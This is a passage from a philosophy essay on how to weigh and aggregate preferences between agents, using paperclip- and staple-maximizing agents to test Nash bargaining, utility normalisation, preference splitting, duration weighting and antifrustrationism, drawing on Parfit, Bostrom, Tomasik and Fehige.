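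If nobody makes anything when the agents fail to agree, both start at zero. A million staples and no paperclip give a product of 0 × 1,000,000 = 0. One paperclip and 999,999 staples give 1 × 999,999. A second paperclip would reduce the product to 1 × 999,998, so the Nash solution is one paperclip and 999,999 staples. Counting the staples in boxes of a thousand divides every product by a thousand and leaves the solution the same.

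The method can also divide steel between an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples as possible. Scaling each agent's preferences from 0 to 1 gives a total of 1 for every division, even one that leaves an agent with nothing. If there is enough steel for a million of either item, the Nash solution is half a million of each.

Bargaining and normalisation are closely connected. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, suggests finding the Nash solution first and then rescaling utilities so that each agent gets 1 from it. In the steel case, the paperclip is then worth 1 and each staple is worth 1/999,999. The Nash solution has a total utility of 2, while a million staples without a paperclip have a total of only about 1.000001, so a utilitarian would choose the Nash solution too. An egalitarian who wants to maximise the worse-off agent's utility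 would also choose it, since no division gives both agents more than 1.

This works whenever we can choose outcomes by lottery and everyone can gain from an agreement. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms, and when a utility is close to 1, a small change in it changes its logarithm by almost the same amount. So if a small shift towards some other outcome increased the total utility, it would also increase the product, which is impossible because the product is already at its maximum.

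Under this scaling, the paperclip is worth 999,999 staples, close to the million we get by scaling from worst to best. But we had to find the solution before we could calculate this figure, so it isn't evidence that the solution is right.

The main defect of bargaining is its heavy dependence on what happens without an agreement. If the staple agent already owns the steel and will make a million staples without a deal, it has nothing to gain from one, so the other agent gets no paperclip. Nash's method also ignores how strongly each agent wants something. An agent who is desperate for a paperclip and one who would mildly like it get the same result if they make the same choices between gambles.

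### Measuring intensity

Tomasik would weigh preferences by intensity, which explains why avoiding torture matters more than getting a cookie. Among humans, we can judge intensity fairly well from faces, voices and what people give up to get what they want. Intensity is much harder to judge in the steel agents. Sacrifices only show how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with another, and each steel agent wants only one thing, so it would give up everything else for it. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom calls comparing the strengths of different people's preferences "a notorious challenge" and sets the problem aside to study how long people hold their preferences.

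Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to measure well-being. One is to count just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can detect. If the equivalent for the steel agents is the smallest change that their sensors register, the paperclip agent notices one step, from no paperclip to at least one. The staple agent notices a million if its counter registers every staple. One paperclip is then worth one staple, as when we counted items. But if we replace the counter with one that registers only every thousandth staple, the staple agent notices only a thousand steps, though it may still want every staple just as much. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note a similar problem with humans, since a more sensitive person would gain more from the same rise in income.

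Another way to compare preferences is to identify pleasure with something physical, such as hormone levels or the rate at which neurons fire. The steel agents have neither. We could measure the current in their circuits, but a machine built from less efficient parts would then have stronger preferences. We could also read the number that a machine stores as its reward, but a programmer could multiply all its rewards by a thousand and it might behave as before.

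Asking about trade-offs doesn't provide a common unit either. We could ask the staple agent how many years with half a million staples would be as good as one year with a million, but the answer would only compare two states of the same agent. Researchers also ask how many people we would have to help in one way to do as much good as helping one person in another way. This does compare different people, but only by relying on the moral judgment we wanted to derive.

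Consciousness might make the problem easier. If both agents had feelings, there could be a fact about which of them felt more strongly, even if we had no way to discover it. If they feel nothing, it isn't clear that there is any fact about whose preference is stronger. We could still measure preferences by intensity of feeling in humans and animals and by some other rule in machines, but we would then need a way to convert one measure into the other.

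### Money and power

Economists often measure preferences by what people are willing to pay. Armstrong shows in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* that several of the rules for scaling utilities can be interpreted in a similar way. For example, if we treat every agent as willing to pay the same amount to have a random decision instead of one made by its worst enemy, we get the rule that equalises the distance from worst to average utility. Equal variance and Nash bargaining don't seem to fit this interpretation.

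These payments are imaginary, and every agent has the same budget. With real money, the richer agent wins. Suppose the paperclip agent has $10, the staple agent has $1,000, and neither can buy steel anywhere else. Each will offer all its money for the last gram, so the gram becomes a staple. If the agents swapped budgets, the gram would become a paperclip, although neither agent's preferences would have changed.

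Tomasik gives the example of an unfeeling billionaire who walks past a homeless girl in winter. Buying her a coat would leave him slightly worse off, and she has no money to compensate him, so the purchase isn't an improvement by the usual economic tests of efficiency. Most people think he should buy it anyway, and they can only justify that by comparing her gain directly with his loss.

Weighting agents by their bargaining power similarly ignores future people, animals and babies, except to the extent that the powerful care about them. Tomasik notes that conservationists who value wilderness might accept a compromise with people who want to reduce wild animals' suffering. If the animals' own preferences counted equally, he thinks, they would overwhelm the conservationists', and the conservationists might then object that the method was biased against them. The result depends largely on who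 gets to take part, which the powerful usually decide.

We can always describe the result of a power struggle as if it came from moral weights. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, explains that if an outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses, then some set of weights makes its total utility the greatest possible. We can work out these weights from the outcome alone. If the staple agent seizes all the steel and makes a million staples, the outcome is efficient, because making a paperclip would mean making one fewer staple. The outcome also gives the greatest total if the paperclip agent's weight is less than a millionth of the staple agent's, but a weight worked out this way only shows which agent won.

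### What happens when there is more steel

To see whether any of these rules gives weight to scale itself, suppose the steel supply grows from enough for one million items to enough for ten million. The paperclip agent still wants one paperclip, but the staple agent can now have ten times as many staples. We can then compare how much full satisfaction is worth to each agent.

| Rule | Staple agent's stake compared with the paperclip agent's, 1 million items | The same, 10 million items |
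|---|---|---|
| Counting items | 1,000,000 times | 10,000,000 times |
| Worst to best | Equal | Equal |
| Equal variance | About 1/290 | About 1/910 |

The larger preference weighs more if the unit is one item (the first rule), the same if it is the distance from worst to best (the second), and less if it is one standard deviation (the third). Nothing in either agent's preferences gives a reason to choose one of these units over the others. Someone who thinks that larger preferences weigh more could count items, but she would need a reason to treat a staple for one agent as equal to a paperclip for another.

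A good measure of intensity would provide such a reason, but it wouldn't always favour the agent who wants more things. If one agent wanted the first paperclip intensely and the other wanted each staple only faintly, the paperclip could outweigh all ten million staples.

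## Whether one large preference is many small ones

We can describe the staple agent as having one preference, for as many staples as possible, or as having a million preferences, one for each staple the steel could make. If every preference counts equally, the second description gives the agent a million times as much weight as the first. Anyone who adds up preferences therefore has to decide what counts as a single preference.

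### Splitting a preference

Both descriptions fit the agent equally well. Suppose it has a million small wants: that there be at least one staple, at least two, and so on up to at least a million. Each has a utility of 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't. When there are *n* staples, exactly *n* of these wants have come true, so their utilities add up to *n*, which is also the utility of the single large preference. The agent makes the same choices on either description, even between gambles, so its behaviour can't show which one is right. (This argument is a reconstruction, as are the other calculations about splitting.)

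In the steel case, if the staple agent has a million wants that each count as much as the paperclip agent's only want, the result is a tie, just as when we count items. If the staple agent has a single want, the result favours the paperclip, just as when we scale from 0 to 1. So asking how many preferences an agent has is another way of asking what unit to measure its preferences in.

If every preference counts equally, whether a human being outweighs a paperclip maximizer depends on how we divide up their preferences. If we count each thing the person wants separately and treat the maximizer's desire for paperclips as one preference, we favour complex preferences. But we could also say that the person has only one preference, for a good life, and that the maximizer has a separate preference for each paperclip, which would favour large preferences.

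Some large preferences can't be split into smaller ones. The agent who wants a chain of 1,000,000 staples considers any shorter chain worthless, so it doesn't want each staple separately. If we split preferences wherever we could, an agent who was glad of any number of staples would get a million times as much weight as this one, although both need the same amount of steel to be fully satisfied. It is hard to see why being willing to accept less should add so much weight.

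A simplicity prior offers some protection. Picking out one of a million staples takes about 20 bits, so the description of each small want is about 20 bits longer than the description of the large one. If weight halves with each extra bit, each small want has 1/1,048,576 of the large one's weight. All million together have about 0.95 of it, so splitting the preference hardly changes how much it counts. (In a language where each small want also needs the characters `>=`, which take 16 bits, splitting would cost the agent nearly all its weight.)

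Keeping this advantage requires accepting the prior, even though it lets one maximizer outweigh all of humanity. A gentler penalty for long descriptions would lose the advantage. Suppose weight is inversely proportional to description length and the large preference takes 1,000 bits to describe. Each small want then takes 1,020 bits and has about 98% of the large preference's weight, so a million small wants together weigh about 980,000 times as much as the large preference.

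We could also require the weights of the parts to add up to the weight of the whole. How finely we split a preference would then make no difference, but we would still need some other way to find the weight of the whole.

### Local and global preferences

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes two ways to judge how well a life fulfils a person's desires. Summative theories assign a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with the size depending on the desire's intensity, and add them up. Global theories count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole.

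Parfit imagines that someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you would always have enough of the drug. Neither the injections nor the desire would be pleasant or painful, unless the desire went unfulfilled for an hour. You would mildly prefer not to become an addict, and would always mildly regret it afterwards. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 1 each day, a summative theory implies that the drug makes your life better by 9 points a day, which Parfit finds implausible.

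Ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have wouldn't fix the summative theory. Someone in great pain intensely desires not to be in that state and would prefer not to have this desire, so if we ignored it, we would have to conclude that her pain isn't bad for her. Global theories give a better reason to ignore the morning desires, which is that you already took them into account when you decided that you would rather not be an addict.

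His other example compares fifty wonderful years with a very long life that is barely worth living. If each wonderful day fulfils a thousand times as much desire as each drab one, the drab life is better on a summative theory once it lasts more than 50,000 years. Parfit thinks he would prefer the fifty years in either life, and that global theories are right to rank the lives by this preference.

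We can extend the idea to the staple agent, although Parfit was writing about what makes a person's life go well, and a preference about staples needn't be about anyone's life. The agent's wish for as many staples as possible already covers every staple, so if we count that wish, we shouldn't also count a separate wish for each staple. This prevents an agent from gaining weight by splitting one preference into many, but it doesn't tell us how much one agent's overall preference counts against another's.

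A participant in an online discussion of the drug asked what would happen if it turned people into paperclip maximizers. An injection completely satisfies the addict for the day, but no number of paperclips would completely satisfy a maximizer. The maximizer's preference might always be 0% satisfied, or each paperclip might satisfy it a little more. If each one does, enough of them should outweigh whatever was bad about creating the preference. For example, if creating it counts for −1,000 and each paperclip for +1, the drug does more good than harm after 1,001 paperclips.

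Another participant replied that no number of paperclips would be enough. On this view, it is bad to give someone a preference that goes against her global preferences, however well we satisfy it later. Once she has the preference, it is also bad to frustrate it. This fits the original case well, since making someone an addict and supplying the drug is worse than not making her one, and making her an addict and then withholding the drug is much worse still. The participant added that creating an unlimited preference isn't infinitely bad, but couldn't say how bad it is.

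A drug that also changed a person's global preferences would be a harder case. Parfit thinks we should consider the preferences someone would have in each possible life and give stronger preferences more weight. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, but only mildly glad to have gone to a party, staying at home gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, a drug might improve someone's life by making her fanatically glad to live in a world with at least one paperclip.

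### How long an agent holds a preference

We can also split preferences by time. In the essay on desire and time, Bostrom imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each live for two hours. Long after they die, someone has to paint a wall a single colour. Alice wanted it yellow throughout her life. Bob wanted it blue for his first hour and green for his second. All three desires were equally strong and equally well informed.

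If we count desires regardless of how long they lasted, the three colours tie. Bostrom argues that this is unfair to Alice. Painting the wall yellow would give her everything she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted. Treating these results as equally good would count Bob's half-satisfaction as much as Alice's full satisfaction, so Bob's preferences would get more weight just because he changed his mind.

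The problem gets worse if Bob changes his mind gradually. Suppose his favourite colour drifts from blue to green, and at each moment he is also content with very similar shades. He then has infinitely many slightly different desires, and any shade between blue and green satisfies infinitely many of them, so Bob would outweigh even a thousand people like Alice who wanted yellow.

Bostrom avoids this by dividing every life into short segments of equal length, which he calls "point-individuals", and giving equal weight to segments that are alike in every other relevant way. With one-minute segments, yellow has 120 supporters, and blue and green have 60 each. With three people like Bob instead of one, blue and green would each have 180 and beat yellow. Halving the length of the segments would double these numbers without changing the result. Time therefore provides a common unit that staples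 don't, although we still need to compare how strongly different people want something in any given minute.

Tomasik similarly proposes counting the moments at which an agent holds a preference. He compares a being that wants the same thing for a billion years with one that appears, wants something for a millisecond and vanishes. If they are otherwise alike, the first being's preference counts about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much. He admits that this may be counterintuitive, since it could make helping the old more important than helping the young. Parfit suspects that it is a weakness in a theory to let the weight of past desires depend on how long they lasted.

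Weighting by duration can also conflict with respect for people's latest wishes. In another of Bostrom's examples, a sailor called Simbad wants for most of his life to be buried at sea, but decides in his last week that he would rather be buried beside his wife. The later wish might deserve priority if it was better informed, or if he always wanted a fitting end to his life and only changed his mind about what was fitting. But if nothing of this kind is true and only the satisfaction of desires matters, Bostrom accepts that Simbad should be buried at sea.

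Counting only a person's most recent desire would favour the churchyard, but Bostrom objects to this rule using special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events have already happened, so they could disagree about which of Alice's desires is her most recent. If only that desire counted, someone with a fast enough spaceship could escape a moral obligation by accelerating.

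For machines, it also matters how we measure the duration of a desire. Bostrom considers human minds that run on computers, and argues that storing a paused mind for a thousand years adds no weight to its desires. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to be king could fall into a dreamless sleep and wake up millennia later with an overwhelming claim to the throne. He therefore measures duration by the amount of experience. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than another has a thousand times as much experience per hour, so its desires gain weight a thousand times as fast.

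By Bostrom's count, doubling the speed of a conscious paperclip maximizer's computer doubles how much its preference counts per hour, even though the preference hasn't changed. If the maximizer isn't conscious, its preference may never gain any weight, because the segments Bostrom counts are moments of consciousness.

### Preferences nobody thinks about

Most people would prefer not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, but have never thought about it. Tomasik points out that everyone seems to have infinitely many preferences like this. If they all matter, we need a way to count them. He wonders whether most of them reduce to a few basic preferences, such as preferences not to be injured or frightened. That would help, but somebody would still have to decide which preferences are basic. A simplicity prior would at least keep the total weight finite, because the more elaborate a preference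 was, the less weight it would have.

We could avoid the problem by counting only preferences that people are thinking about. Bostrom is sympathetic to this, and has already argued that desires gain no weight during dreamless sleep. Suppose Joe strongly wants to visit the moon but isn't thinking about it. If this desire counted whenever he was conscious, it would count while he dreamed about chess and stop counting when he went back into dreamless sleep. Bostrom finds it implausible that a dream about something else should make this difference.

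This view may seem to make it acceptable to kill someone who never thinks about staying alive. Bostrom replies that killing this person would still frustrate desires the person does think about, such as going on a ski trip. But if desires count only when people are conscious of them, we may wonder whether the experience is what really matters. Bostrom doesn't draw that conclusion, though he thinks his argument may tempt others to.

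Tomasik considers a stricter rule that would count only preferences about one's present state, and only while one is thinking about them. He rejects it because he wants to reduce suffering in the world, not just believe that he has. The rule would give no weight to a preference about distant suffering, even while he was thinking about it.

Counting the time an agent spends thinking about each preference would keep the agent from gaining anything by splitting one preference into many, though this is again a reconstruction. If the staple agent thinks about each of a million staples for a microsecond, that takes one second in total, the same as a second spent thinking about staples in general.

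But this method favours agents with a single aim. A conscious maximizer might think about paperclips all day, while a mother might spend ten minutes a day thinking about her children's safety. If both preferences were equally intense, the maximizer's would gain 144 times as much weight each day. A person who wants many things has to divide her attention among them, so each of her preferences would count for less, even though caring about more things doesn't make any of them less important to her.

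### Manufactured preferences

So far, we have divided up the preferences of existing agents. We could also create new preferences that are easy to satisfy. As *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains, we can make preferences and the world match by changing either one. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, preference utilitarians usually assume we should give her the apple, not make her prefer the banana. But the sum of satisfied preferences can be just as high either way.

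Tomasik gives the example of making everyone prefer that 2 + 2 = 4. This preference is certain to be satisfied, so if satisfied preferences are good in themselves, giving it to everyone would make the world better. We might exclude it because it can't affect any choice, since its utility function is constant, like that of an agent that doesn't care about anything.

That exclusion wouldn't cover tiny agents that each want a single bit of computer memory to be on instead of off. The bit really could be off, so each agent has something to lose, but keeping it on takes almost no resources. If each agent took up 1,000 bits (an invented figure), a one-terabyte drive would hold eight billion of them, about as many as there are people. Simple preferences could dominate the sum without weighing more than complex ones, because the same resources can produce far more of them. Weighting by description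 length would help here, as it does against agents who copy themselves, but it would again disadvantage people who share a wish.

Replacing the preferences of existing people raises a similar problem. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that replaces a man's desires with ones that are better satisfied. He wouldn't be deceived, and any new relationships would be real. If more satisfaction over a lifetime is always better for him, he should take the pill, even if frustrating his old desires is bad for him. Someone who loves his family may reasonably object that he wants things to go well for them, not to have desires that are easier to satisfy.

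Bostrom argues that, other things equal, giving someone ten more years of life satisfies more desires than creating a new person who lives for ten years, because the existing person has already wished for their later years to go well and nobody has yet wished this for the new person. But this advantage is limited, and enough new agents could still outweigh it.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, describes two versions of the theory that well-being consists in getting what we want. On the "proactive" version, a person benefits from acquiring new desires that are satisfied. On the "reactive" version, a person can benefit only when desires they already have are satisfied, so this version gives us no reason to make everyone prefer that 2 + 2 = 4. Dietz traces the distinction to Brian Barry, who compared it to the view in population ethics that we should make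 people happy but needn't make happy people.

Dietz argues that every general formulation of the reactive version has significant drawbacks. One difficulty is that we can't simply ignore desires that don't exist yet. Dangerous waste buried today may frustrate the wishes of people born a century from now. Their wishes should count, but which people will exist may depend on what we do. Tomasik suggests judging each option by the preferences of everyone who would exist if we chose it. This determines whose preferences to count, but not whether creating a satisfied preference is itself an improvement.

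### Anti-frustrationism

Christoph Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, we are responsible for satisfying the preferences that exist but have no reason to create more of them.

On this view, a satisfied preference adds 0 to the utilitarian sum, the same as an absent preference, and a frustrated preference subtracts from it. The tiny agents on the drive therefore add nothing when their bits are on, and they make the world worse if a power cut turns the bits off. This gives us a reason not to create them unless we are certain that we can satisfy their preferences.

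The same scoring has a severe drawback. Suppose ten billion people get everything they want, except that one of them has a paper cut she would rather not have. Each satisfied preference counts for 0 and her unsatisfied one counts for slightly less than 0, so the total is negative. An empty world has no preferences, so its total is 0 and the scoring ranks it as better. The result would be the same with ten trillion happy people.

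This doesn't directly imply that we should destroy the world, because most people want to go on living, and killing them would frustrate that wish. Many also want humanity to continue after they die. But each new generation will have frustrated preferences, and over enough generations these could outweigh the wishes of everyone alive now (this extension is a reconstruction). Fehige's paper has many critics, and the Center on Long-Term Risk considers the critiques by Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug the most interesting.

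Anti-frustrationism also makes scale matter when we decide which agents to create. Creating an agent who wants at least one paperclip does no harm as long as there is a paperclip. A paperclip maximizer could always have more, so its preference is always partly frustrated, and there is no point of complete satisfaction from which to measure how far it falls short. Someone could therefore object to creating the maximizer while believing that, once it exists, its preference weighs as much as anyone else's.

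The number of preferences still matters. If the staple agent gets 500,000 of a possible million staples, we could say that one preference is half frustrated or that 500,000 small ones are completely frustrated. If every preference counts equally, creating the agent is a million times as bad under the second description as under the first.

Tomasik is sure that creating a frustrated preference is bad, but less sure that creating a satisfied one is good. We could compromise by giving satisfied preferences a small positive value, so that a nearly perfect world could be better than an empty one. But if a frustrated human wish counts for −1 and each tiny agent on the drive counts for a billionth of a point, the eight billion agents would make up for eight frustrated human wishes, and a second drive would make up for another eight.
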